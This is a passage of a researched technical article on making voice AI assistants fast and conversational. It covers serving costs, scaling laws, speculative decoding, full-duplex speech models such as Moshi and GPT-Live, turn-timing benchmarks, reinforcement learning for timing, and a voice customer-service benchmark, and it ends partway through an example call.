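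The estimate leaves out the time needed to read the key-value cache. A hypothetical model with 60 layers might store eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, with 128 one-byte numbers in each key or value. That is about 0.12 megabytes per token, or about 12 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Reading this cache adds 1.5 milliseconds to every token, which doubles the time for the faster model in the table. The estimate also leaves out network delay, waiting in a queue and, for many voice systems, converting speech to text and back. Large models run on several chips at once, which combines the chips' bandwidth but adds time for exchanging results between them.

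The biggest omission is that a chip can serve many users at once. It can read a weight once and use it for many people's tokens in the same step, which makes each token cheaper. With one-byte weights and 312 operations per byte, about 150 people could share each read before arithmetic became the bottleneck. But the chip must also read a separate cache for each person, and larger groups make each step slower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this as a trade-off between cost per token and the speed that each user gets. A company can therefore give each user more speed by putting fewer people on each chip, but each token then costs more.

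### Smaller models, trained for longer

Hardware and serving software can change after training, but a model's size can't easily change. Developers have to choose it before pretraining, and for years the standard guide to that choice ignored serving. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 modelled the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

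where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. A developer can reach the same loss with a large model and less data or with a smaller model and more data. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best balance came out at around 20 tokens per parameter.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of answering users. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six, because it also has to work out how to adjust every weight. If users send and receive $M$ tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is roughly

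$$C = 6ND + 2NM$$

Both terms shrink when $N$ is smaller, but a smaller model needs a larger $D$ to reach the same loss. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model would save about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations in serving. The extra training would reduce the net saving to $1.7 \times 10^{22}$, or 17% of the total. The saving grows with heavier use. At 10 trillion tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data can replace a 30-billion-parameter one and save 28%.

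Popular assistants get far more use than that. Serving uses as much compute as training when $M = 3D$. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so serving would match that training compute after 45 trillion tokens. If each message and its reply add 500 tokens, ChatGPT would have reached that total in about five weeks at its June 2025 rate of traffic. The smaller model would also have generated text faster, roughly in proportion to its reduction in size.

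Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, and the loss kept falling. It fell more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predicted, so those formulas overestimate the benefit of very long training. Developers still train on many tokens per parameter. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter.

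The formula also requires a guess about future demand. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can measure $M$ in advance and proposes a scaling law that doesn't need it. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) includes the arrangement of a model's parameters in its law, because two models with the same number of parameters can run at different speeds depending on how they are arranged. The researchers fitted the law to models of 80 to 297 million parameters and tested its predictions on 3-billion-parameter models.

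In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) let models attempt each question several times but fixed the total compute for the attempts, so smaller models got more tries. On all eight test tasks, a small model with very long training beat the best Chinchilla-style model. On simple arithmetic reasoning, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9%, while one with 901 million scored 18.4%.

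This overstates the case for small models in a chat product. The small model got about 27 tries at each question and the large one got about one, and a question counted as solved if any try was right. A chatbot normally shows one reply, so it would also need a way to pick the right try. All the models were also tiny by current standards. The results after further training on three of the tasks may be more relevant to assistants. The small models still did better, but the best balance moved a little towards larger models with less pretraining data. Roberts and colleagues connect this shift to earlier evidence that models with very long pretraining are harder to tune. A developer who plans to tune a model into an assistant should therefore probably choose a slightly larger model and less pretraining data than results from pretrained models alone would suggest.

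### Mixtures of experts and cheaper attention

Another way to gain speed is to use only part of a large model at a time. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in each such layer. The model in the earlier example can store knowledge in all 276 billion parameters but reads only 12 billion to write a token, which takes 1.5 milliseconds instead of 34.5.

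The advantage shrinks on a busy server. Different people's tokens use different experts, so a chip serving 150 people at once may have to read most of the 276 billion parameters at every step. All the parameters must also fit in memory, however few each token uses. Ma and Patterson count mixtures of experts among the trends that make serving harder, because these models need more memory and more communication between chips, though they improve quality for a modest increase in training cost.

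A smaller model or a mixture of experts still has to look back over the whole conversation, so developers also change attention to make this faster. In the original design, each layer has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. If the invented 60-layer model had 64 heads and no sharing, its cache for 100,000 tokens would be eight times as large, and reading it would take about 12 milliseconds per token instead of 1.5. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so the time per token stops rising with the length of the conversation. But the summary can't keep every detail, and the user may later ask about one that was lost.

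These designs determine the shape of the weights, so developers normally choose them before pretraining. The precision of the weights is easier to change later. Four-bit weights would halve both times per token in the table but might reduce quality.

### Drafting with a smaller model

Speculative decoding makes a large model write faster without changing what it writes. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The large model then checks them in one pass, much as it processes input during prefill, so the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

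The system checks the draft's tokens in order. It accepts a token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the large model gives $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability the draft model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$. This compensates exactly for the tokens the draft model proposes too rarely, so the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the system accepts the whole draft, the large model's pass also supplies one more token.

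Suppose the draft has $\gamma$ tokens and the system accepts each one with probability $a$, independently of the others. A pass always produces one token. It produces a second if the first proposal was accepted, a third if the first two were, and so on. The expected number of tokens is therefore

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{\gamma} = \frac{1 - a^{\gamma+1}}{1 - a}$$

With four proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. If the large model takes 34.5 milliseconds per pass and the draft model takes 1.5 milliseconds per proposed token, a round takes 40.5 milliseconds, or about 12 milliseconds per token. That is nearly three times as fast as the large model alone. With an acceptance rate of 0.5, a round yields only 1.94 tokens on average, and the time rises to about 21 milliseconds per token.

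Real acceptance rates vary within a single reply, since the end of a stock phrase is easier to guess than a surname. The method also speeds up replies less on a crowded server, where the arithmetic hardware is already busy with other people's tokens. It gives developers a reason to pretrain a small model alongside the large one, on similar data and with the same set of tokens, so that its guesses match the large model's. They can also train the large model with extra outputs that predict several tokens ahead, so that it can draft tokens itself.

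### Time to think

Reasoning tokens add directly to the silence at the start. If a model writes $r$ of them before it answers, then

$$T_{\text{first}} = T_{\text{prefill}} + r\,t$$

so the time per token now matters even on a phone call. In one second, a model that takes 1.5 milliseconds per token can write about 660 reasoning tokens, while one that takes 34.5 can write 28. A smaller or sparser model can spend the time it saves on thinking before it speaks, and that may be worth more in conversation than the knowledge a bigger model would have had.

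Voice models with adjustable thinking show how extra time affects performance. Thinking Machines lists results for two such models at their lowest and highest settings. Delay is the time before the model takes its turn on FD-bench V1, a test of timing in spoken exchanges. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran both models on Audio MultiChallenge, which measures how well models follow instructions in spoken conversations.

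| Model | Thinking | Delay | Audio MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2.0 | minimal | 1.18 s | 37.6 |
| GPT-realtime-2.0 | highest | 1.63 s | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | minimal | 0.57 s | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | high | 0.94 s | 36.1 |

Each model gained nine to eleven points for less than half a second of extra delay. Google DeepMind (2026) gives the same two scores for Gemini. However, the delays and scores come from different tests, and a model may think longer about a harder question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems. High thinking raised Gemini's score from 70.5% to 95.9% and its response time from 0.96 to 2.98 seconds. The extra two seconds are probably closer to what a caller with a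 hard question would notice.

The gain also depends on the task. On VoiceBench's spoken version of IFEval, which tests simpler instructions, GPT-realtime-2.0 rose only from 81.7 to 83.2 with maximum thinking, while Gemini rose from 67.6 to 82.8. Extra thinking can add little when the model would have handled the request without it.

A router is meant to avoid this waste by sending easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. OpenAI launched one in ChatGPT alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the router raised the use of reasoning models among free users from less than 1% to 7%. But on 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to ChatGPT Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users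 to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that these users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* takes this to mean that users prefer speed to smarter answers. If so, the people in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, who rated slower replies as more thoughtful, might not have chosen the slower assistant for themselves. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on one unnamed person. OpenAI also had a financial reason to roll back the router, since reasoning models cost more to run.

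Routing is also harder in a conversation than for separate questions. A message such as "10 more" doesn't show how difficult the task is, so the router needs the earlier turns too. If the fast model and the reasoning model have different weights, they can't share a key-value cache. After a switch in the middle of a long chat, the new model therefore has to process the whole conversation before it can start its reply.

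Many products now let people choose how much the model thinks before it replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, paying users in mid-2026 can pick Instant or Thinking, turn automatic switching on or off, and set the level of thinking effort. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* describes a similar control for developers, with four levels from minimal to high. Phone callers can't comfortably choose a setting before every question, so the developer usually has to choose for them. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* lists five levels for GPT-Realtime-2, with low as the default to keep delays short on simple requests. Developers can also have a quick model keep talking while a slower one works on the hard question.

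## What must change for a model to listen and speak at once?

Even with a fast model, a voice product needs a way to determine when the model should start talking. People on the phone stop mid-sentence to think, say "mm-hm" while the other person is speaking, and interrupt with corrections. ChatGPT Voice has used three designs that handle this differently, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains why the company replaced the first two.

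### From a chain of models to a continuous stream

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, a chain of separate models that each do one step. Suppose a caller says, "I'd like a table for sixteen." A voice-activity detector, a small program that tells speech from other sound, waits until the caller has been silent for a set time. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Every step adds delay, and Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, in *Moshi*, put the total at several seconds. The chain also loses information. A transcript doesn't show that the caller was laughing, and if the recogniser writes "sixty", the language model has no recording to check it against.

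A turn-based speech model, such as the one behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, does the whole job in one network. Software called a codec converts the caller's voice into tokens, the model writes sound tokens in reply, and the codec converts those back into a voice. This removes the handovers between models and lets the caller's tone affect the reply. But the model can't start until it has a complete turn, so the product still needs a detector for the end of the turn. The model also receives no new input while it is speaking, so if the caller talks over it, other software has to notice and cut the reply off.

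A system that detects the end of a turn by silence must choose between slow replies and interruptions. Suppose it ends the caller's turn after half a second of silence. Every reply then starts at least half a second after the caller stops speaking, more than twice the usual gap between people, and the system still interrupts a caller who needs 0.8 seconds to find a booking number. Raising the limit to one second would prevent that interruption, but it would add another half-second to every reply and still cut off anyone who pauses for 1.2 seconds.

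No silence threshold works for everyone, because a pause within a turn can easily last longer than the gap between two turns. People tell the difference from the words and the intonation. "My booking number is" is unfinished however long the silence after it, but a detector that only measures sound can't use the wording. Background noise can also cause errors, as can an "mm-hm" from the caller, which may stop the assistant mid-sentence.

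A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. It divides time into short steps. At each step it takes in the newest piece of the caller's sound and produces a piece of its own, which is often silence. At step $t$ it predicts its output $a_t$ from

$$p(a_t \mid u_1, \dots, u_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where each $u$ is a piece of the caller's sound. Nothing in this formula marks the end of a turn. The model outputs speech when speech has become likely enough, and the caller's words, tone and pauses all affect how likely it is. In exchange, the model has to run constantly, even while nobody is talking, and it needs training data with realistic timing.

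### Moshi and BayLing-Duplex

Kyutai (2024), a research lab in Paris, built Moshi, one of the first full-duplex models that outsiders could download. It combines a 7-billion-parameter text model called Helium with a codec called Mimi. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes Moshi's three parallel streams, which carry the user's speech, Moshi's speech and the text of Moshi's speech. The streams advance together in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step Moshi predicts the text before the sound. Kyutai says this makes Moshi smarter, presumably because the speech can then draw on what Helium learned from text. The user's stream never stops, so Moshi processes an interruption like any other input.

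*BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) gets a similar result from a single sequence of tokens. It starts with GLM-4-Voice, a turn-based speech model with 9 billion parameters, and adds no new layers. Each block of the sequence covers 0.8 seconds and holds ten tokens of the user's speech, five of text and ten of the assistant's speech. Four special tokens in the text part control the timing: one keeps the assistant silent, one opens a reply, one marks that the text is complete but the speech is not, and one marks that both are complete.

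In the paper's example, the user asks what time it is and the assistant begins to answer. A second later the user says, "Wait, Beijing Time!" The next blocks contain those words as input, so the model predicts the token that ends its reply, then silence, then the token that opens a new reply. Because this is ordinary next-token prediction, existing training and serving software can handle it.

Training it was harder than the layout suggests. The silence token fills most of a typical conversation, while the token that opens a reply appears once per turn. With equal weight on every token, the model learned to stay silent almost permanently and answered within three seconds in only 60.3% of tests. Fang and colleagues therefore gave each position $i$ its own weight $\omega_i$ in the loss:

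$$L = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i \ell_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual penalty for giving the true token a low probability. Cutting the weight of silence to 0.1 and raising the weight of the tokens that open and end a reply to 10 brought the success rate to 88.9%.

They then tuned the model on pairs of conversations with identical words but different timing. The assistant answers 0.8 seconds after the user finishes in the good version, and two to five seconds after in the bad one. Other pairs taught the model to stop sooner when interrupted. The success rate rose to 92.0%, compared with 71.9% for Moshi, and the average time to stop after an interruption fell from 1.51 to 1.10 seconds. The model's answers were about as good as those of a turn-based model trained on the same data.

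But the training and test audio was all clean synthetic speech, which probably favoured BayLing-Duplex over Moshi. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 voice models on 4,691 short clips, about half of them from real conversations. BayLing-Duplex took its turn in time in only 11.7% of the relevant clips, compared with 36.2% for Moshi. The 0.8-second blocks are a likely reason. Some of the clips call for an immediate answer, but BayLing-Duplex can't react faster than one block, and every reply in its training data came after the same 0.8-second gap.

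### What FD-bench measures

Developers of full-duplex models usually report scores on FD-bench, short for Full-Duplex-Bench. Version 1, introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025), plays recordings to a model and measures when it talks. In the recordings, the user pauses mid-turn, finishes a turn, interrupts, or talks at length while the model should only acknowledge. The benchmark counts the model's speech as an acknowledgement if it lasts under a second and contains fewer than two words, and counts anything longer as a takeover.

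Takeovers are good when the user has finished and bad when the user has only paused, so a model has to do well on both to be usable. *SteerablePlex* (2026) lists results for several systems, including Nvidia's PersonaPlex, which adds control over voice and role to Moshi, and Freeze-Omni, a cascaded system with a voice-activity detector:

| System | Takes over during a real pause | Replies when the turn ends | Average delay |
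|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| PersonaPlex | 71.8% | 98.3% | 0.02 s |
| SteerablePlex | 50.0% | 100% | 0.16 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

Moshi had a very short average delay, but it also talked over nearly every pause. Gemini Live interrupted far less, but it was slow and didn't reply to about a third of the finished turns. The average delay includes only clips in which the system replied, so missed turns don't increase it.

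Version 1.5 tests overlapping speech. The user may interrupt, say something like "mm-hm", or turn to talk to somebody else, and other people may be talking in the background. A good assistant stops for the interruption and ignores most of the rest. Dong and colleagues count 727 test clips in version 1, just over half of them real, and 499 in version 1.5, all synthetic. Both versions use prerecorded user speech, so the user can't react to the model.

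### The Thinking Machines interaction model

Thinking Machines, an AI company, announced its interaction model in May 2026. Full-duplex audio already existed, as the software blogger Sean Goedecke points out, and Thinking Machines lists Moshi, PersonaPlex, Nemotron VoiceChat and Seeduplex as earlier examples. The company's model is much larger than Moshi and takes in video as well as sound.

The model alternates between reading 200 milliseconds of input and writing 200 milliseconds of output, all in one token sequence. The company calls these slices micro-turns. If the user talks while the model is talking, the user's words appear in the sequence between slices of the model's speech. Silence takes up slices too, so the sequence directly records how much time has passed. A user can therefore ask it for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. A turn-based model can't do this by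 itself, because it only runs when somebody has finished speaking.

Many models that handle sound and images rely on large encoders, which are separate, often pretrained networks that convert each input into a form the language model can use. Thinking Machines replaced these with very light layers. The model receives sound as a rough record of the energy in each frequency band, and a small network processes each image in patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Another small component turns the model's output into sound. The company trained all of these from scratch together with the main network. Developers can't easily add layers like these to a finished text model, so this design affects pretraining as well as tuning.

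Answering within a slice leaves little time to reason, so a second model handles search, tool use and long reasoning in the background. The interaction model sends it the whole conversation and keeps talking to the user while it works. The background model returns results in pieces, and the interaction model brings them up when they fit what the user is doing. On Big Bench Audio, the set of spoken reasoning problems, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, about the same as GPT-realtime-2.0 with a high level of thinking.

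The slices also made the model harder to serve. Software for running language models is designed for a long input followed by a long reply, and it does some bookkeeping for each request, but every user now sends five tiny requests a second. Thinking Machines changed its servers to keep each conversation open in the chip's memory and append every slice to it, and contributed a version of this change to SGLang, an open serving program. It also rewrote low-level routines, including those for the model's mixture-of-experts layers, to reduce the delay in processing each slice.

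The model must also finish processing each slice within 200 milliseconds. By the earlier estimate, a model that reads 12 billion parameters per token needs at least 1.5 milliseconds for each token, so it can process at most about 130 tokens in that time. A model that read all 276 billion parameters for every token could process at most five. This helps explain why the company's larger models are still too slow for live use, though it planned to release some later in 2026.

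On FD-bench v1, the model took its turn after 0.40 seconds, or about two slices, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest competitor tested. On v1.5 it scored 77.8, and the next best system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking, scored 54.3. More thinking lowered Gemini's score to 45.5 at its high setting and raised GPT-realtime-2.0's by only one point. The interaction model did less well on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests how well models follow instructions in spoken conversation. Its score of 43.4 beat every model that answered without extended thinking, but GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 48.5 at its highest setting.

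FD-bench doesn't test some of what the design makes possible, such as reacting to what a user does on camera. A typical commercial system reacts only to sound, so if a user on camera asks it to count push-ups, it may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent. Thinking Machines adapted existing video tests to measure this kind of task, and says the other models it tried stayed silent or gave wrong answers.

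Long sessions remain a problem. An hour of conversation contains 18,000 slices, whether or not anybody speaks. Thinking Machines doesn't say how many tokens a slice holds, but BayLing-Duplex's layout, with 25 tokens every 0.8 seconds, would produce 112,500 tokens in an hour. A transcript of an hour of non-stop talk would be about 10,000 words. Thinking Machines says its design handles short and medium sessions well, but very long ones still need careful context management. The design also needs a reliable connection, since a late slice disrupts the conversation.

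### GPT-Live and delegation

In July 2026, OpenAI brought the same two ideas, continuous interaction and a slower model in the background, to ChatGPT Voice, where GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default. More than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT through Voice, Dictation and similar features. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking, and the user can ask it to stay quiet and listen.

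GPT-Live delegates anything that needs search or harder reasoning to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. If a caller asks which of three flights allows free date changes, GPT-Live passes the request on, keeps talking about the trip while the other model searches, and then works the result into the conversation. OpenAI can swap in a better background model without retraining the voice model. However, delegation helps only if GPT-Live passes on the questions that are too hard for it instead of answering them itself with too much confidence.

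Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they pay five cents a minute for the voice layer, plus the cost of a background model of their choice, which can come from another company. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on FD-bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's earlier voice model for developers.

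Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than its previous turn-based systems. Language learners often pause to search for a word, so a detector that relies on silence has trouble telling when they have finished speaking. OpenAI chose to feature this customer, so other products may see a smaller change. In OpenAI's tests, people who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode.

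### Pretraining needs recordings with real timing

Ordinary recordings can teach a model pronunciation and tone, but a podcast usually mixes all the voices into one track, so it is hard to separate two people who talk at once. The most useful recordings keep each speaker on a separate channel. The model can then treat one person as the user and learn to predict what the other says and when they stay silent.

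Multi-channel recordings of conversation are scarce. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (Chen and Yu, 2025) lists six public collections, totaling about 2,500 hours. Nearly 2,000 of those hours come from Fisher, a collection of American telephone calls between strangers. A newer collection, Seamless Interaction, has 4,000 hours. Fang and colleagues say a full-duplex model usually requires millions of hours of audio for pretraining, plus tens of thousands of hours of two-channel conversation.

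Developers fill the gap in training data with synthetic conversations. Kyutai used Helium to write scripts and a speech synthesiser to voice them, producing 20,000 hours of dialogue with varied accents and recording conditions. Fang and colleagues avoided most of this work by starting from a pretrained speech model, which they then trained on 400,000 synthetic conversations. Synthetic speech is poor material for teaching timing, though, because, as Chen and Yu note, it doesn't capture how people overlap or adapt their rhythm to each other. A model trained on scripts with a fixed pause after every question can learn to leave that pause without learning when a shorter one would be better.

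Real recordings have a different weakness. Most are small talk between equals, whereas people who call an assistant want help, and the best timing may differ between settings. Dong and colleagues found that models waited less reliably in meetings, where speakers may pause longer without giving up their turn, than in other settings. They recommend training on a wider range of conversations.

### Tuning with rewards for timing

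Training a model directly on more recordings of real conversation doesn't necessarily fix its timing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, tuned one model with human conversations and another without them, and tested both on held-out Fisher calls. The model that had imitated people had an average error of 1.14 seconds in when to start speaking, compared with 0.98 seconds for the other model, and it ended 78.9% of its turns on time, compared with 92.1%.

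One explanation is that next-token prediction spreads its attention over every token, while good timing depends on a few. Starting to talk in the middle of somebody's pause may involve only one or two badly predicted tokens, which hardly affects the average loss but spoils the conversation. Reinforcement learning can reward the timing itself. Li and colleagues had their model generate several continuations of short passages around important moments, such as the end of a turn, and scored the start of each reply with

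$$R = e^{-\tau^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is how many seconds the model started before or after the human speaker in the recording, and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance, which can differ for early and late starts. A reply at the same moment as the human's earns 1, and one that is off by $\sigma$ earns about 0.61. Other terms rewarded acknowledgements at suitable moments and penalised talking on after an interruption. The average error fell to 0.69 seconds and the share of turns ended on time rose to 98.7%. Accuracy on factual and reasoning questions rose slightly, perhaps because the training left most of each conversation alone.

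Kyutai had worked on similar methods for some time. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built more than 150,000 pairs of better and worse replies from raw conversations, covering both what a model said and when it spoke. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) gave each of FD-bench's four situations its own reward. Software extracted up to 2,000 clips of each situation from Seamless Interaction, according to *moshika-rl-seamless*, Kyutai's page for the released model.

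| What happens in the clip | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| The speaker pauses mid-turn | staying silent |
| The speaker finishes | starting to reply soon |
| The speaker talks at length | short acknowledgements close to where the human listener gave them |
| The speaker interrupts | replying soon after the interruption ends |

For acknowledgements, the reward is an F1 score, which falls both when the model misses a suitable moment and when it speaks at the wrong one:

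$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{model's acknowledgements} + \text{human's acknowledgements}}$$

If the human listener said "mm-hm" four times and the model said it three times, twice at the right moment, the reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the model took over the conversation instead, that also counts as an error.

For each clip, the model produces several continuations, and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Rewarding speed alone could teach the model to reply quickly regardless of content, so another language model also scores a transcript of the reply for relevance and naturalness. Removing this score worsened almost every measure, including some timing measures.

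Training on Seamless Interaction reduced the share of real pauses in which Moshi took over from 52.8% to 46.3%, and raised the share of finished turns it replied to from 73.9% to 95.8%. Its delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 to 0.41 seconds. The rewards also had to balance each other. In a version trained on Fisher, leaving out the clips with pauses raised the takeover rate from 42% to 74% and made replies faster, while leaving out the clips with finished turns made the model less likely to take over during pauses but slower to reply. *ASPIRin* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made Moshi more likely to answer and increased takeovers during pauses and acknowledgements by 18 to 27%.

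These gains depend on how the test is run. Moshi's takeover rate before training was 52.8% in Kyutai's tests but 98.0% in the earlier table. Kyutai adds three seconds of silence at the start of each clip so that Moshi can finish its opening phrase before the user speaks, which probably explains much of the difference. *HiPLEX* (2026) re-tested the released model and found takeovers in every synthetic pause, where Ohashi and colleagues had reported 30.7%. On real pauses the gap was smaller, at 59.7% against 46.3%. The test setup may again be responsible, but nobody has established the cause. PersonaPlex's safety scores also fell after it trained on Fisher's friendly phone calls, so the training data affected more than timing.

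Models still rarely give short acknowledgements while listening. Dong and colleagues tested four commercial systems, and the best produced a suitable acknowledgement in 3.8% of the clips that called for one. Most open full-duplex models did no better. Raon-SpeechChat reached 31.0% after training with a special token for acknowledgements and a separate loss term for them. Evidently, the ability to speak while listening doesn't produce acknowledgements without training aimed at them. The test did not include GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model.

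### Can a separate turn detector do the job?

Thinking Machines argues that interaction has to be part of the model. It cites "the bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat hand-designed systems. A turn detector is far less capable than the language model behind it, yet it controls when that model may listen and speak. The company expects timing to improve as models grow if the model handles it directly.

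That expectation is still a prediction, because Thinking Machines has published results for only one size of interaction model. The training results above also complicate the appeal to the bitter lesson, since they still rely on hand design, now in the reward signal instead of the product. Kyutai's researchers wrote a rule for each behaviour by hand and acknowledge that this becomes harder as the number of behaviours grows.

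Separate detectors have also improved. Chen and Yu describe some that use the transcript as well as silence, so they can recognise that "my booking number is" is unfinished. One type uses a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters, a twenty-fourth of the number the Thinking Machines model uses for each token. DuplexCascade, one of the systems in *M3-DuplexBench*, keeps the chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser but runs them on a continuous stream and lets a language model control the turns. Freeze-Omni is a compromise that leaves its language model unchanged and adds a component that predicts from the model's internal state whether to speak.

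A developer with a separate detector can replace the language model whenever a better one comes out. A developer of a full-duplex model would first have to train the new language model on scarce conversational data, and it may lose ability in the process. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Li and colleagues list Moshi at 25.9%, about what guessing would get, and their own full-duplex model at 73.7%. Kimi-Audio, a turn-based model, scores 83.5%. But these models differ in much more than how they handle turns, and Fang and colleagues found almost no loss when they compared two versions of the same model.

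Delegation weakens both objections. The voice model must converse well and detect when to pass a request to a background model, which can supply most of the knowledge and reasoning and is as easy to replace as any part of a chain. The developer still has to pay to run the voice model throughout the call.

Even a good detector can only determine when a turn starts and ends. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) says chained systems struggle with interruptions whose meaning matters and with subtle acknowledgements. The four commercial systems that Dong and colleagues tested fit this description. They stopped every time a user interrupted and waited through 89 to 99.8% of pauses, but they kept talking in only 57 to 73% of the cases where they should have, and they almost never acknowledged the speaker. Dong and colleagues class these systems as full-duplex, but Thinking Machines says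 most commercial voice systems still use detectors.

Learned interaction has a clear advantage for translating during speech, correcting someone mid-sentence or reacting to video, because a system that uses a detector to wait for turns can't do these things. The case is weaker for ordinary questions and answers. Thinking Machines compared its model with other companies' products, and OpenAI compared GPT-Live with its own older models, so the systems differed in their language models and training data as well as in how they handled turns. A fairer test would use real callers to compare a full-duplex version of a language model with the same model paired with a modern detector that reads the transcript. OpenAI has kept turn detection available in GPT-Live-1 for developers whose products depend on explicit turns.

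## How much ability is lost when the same task is spoken?

A voice assistant can time its turns perfectly and still fail to change a caller's delivery address. FD-bench wouldn't detect this, because it measures when a model talks, not whether the caller got what they wanted. Other benchmarks check whether a customer-service assistant completed the task, but mostly with typed messages. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds AI customer-service agents.

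Their benchmark, τ-voice, reuses 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark: 114 for an online shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 50 for an airline. The assistant must follow a written company policy and use software tools to look up and change records. When the call ends, a program compares the company's database with the correct result, so a call that leaves the wrong address on file scores zero, however pleasant the conversation was. Text assistants get the same tasks, tools and scoring, so the two sets of results are comparable.

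GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's words, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, wait for their turn and speak over a quiet phone line. The realistic condition adds street or household noise, gaps in the sound and a wider range of accents. Callers also cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and talk to other people in the room.

| Model | Typed | Spoken, clean | Spoken, realistic |
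|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | – | 31% | 26% |

In realistic audio, the voice systems completed less than half as many tasks as GPT-5 did in text.

### One failed call

Ray and colleagues introduce the problem with an invented call. Noise and an unfamiliar accent cause the assistant to mishear a customer's name, so it can't find the account. If the customer spells the name out, the assistant has to hear each letter correctly, combine letters from several turns and then retry the search.

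One of their recorded test calls, with Gemini Live, gets through this stage but fails later. The simulated caller, Mei Patel, is on a busy street and wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one with the fewest pieces, and to correct her address. After she explains this, the assistant searches for an email address she never gave, pat.doe@example.com, and finds no account. She can't remember her email, so the assistant asks for her name and zip code. She spells her first name and the P of her surname before the assistant talks over her. It then asks for the rest, she gives the remaining four letters and the zip code, and a minute into the call it has combined the parts correctly.

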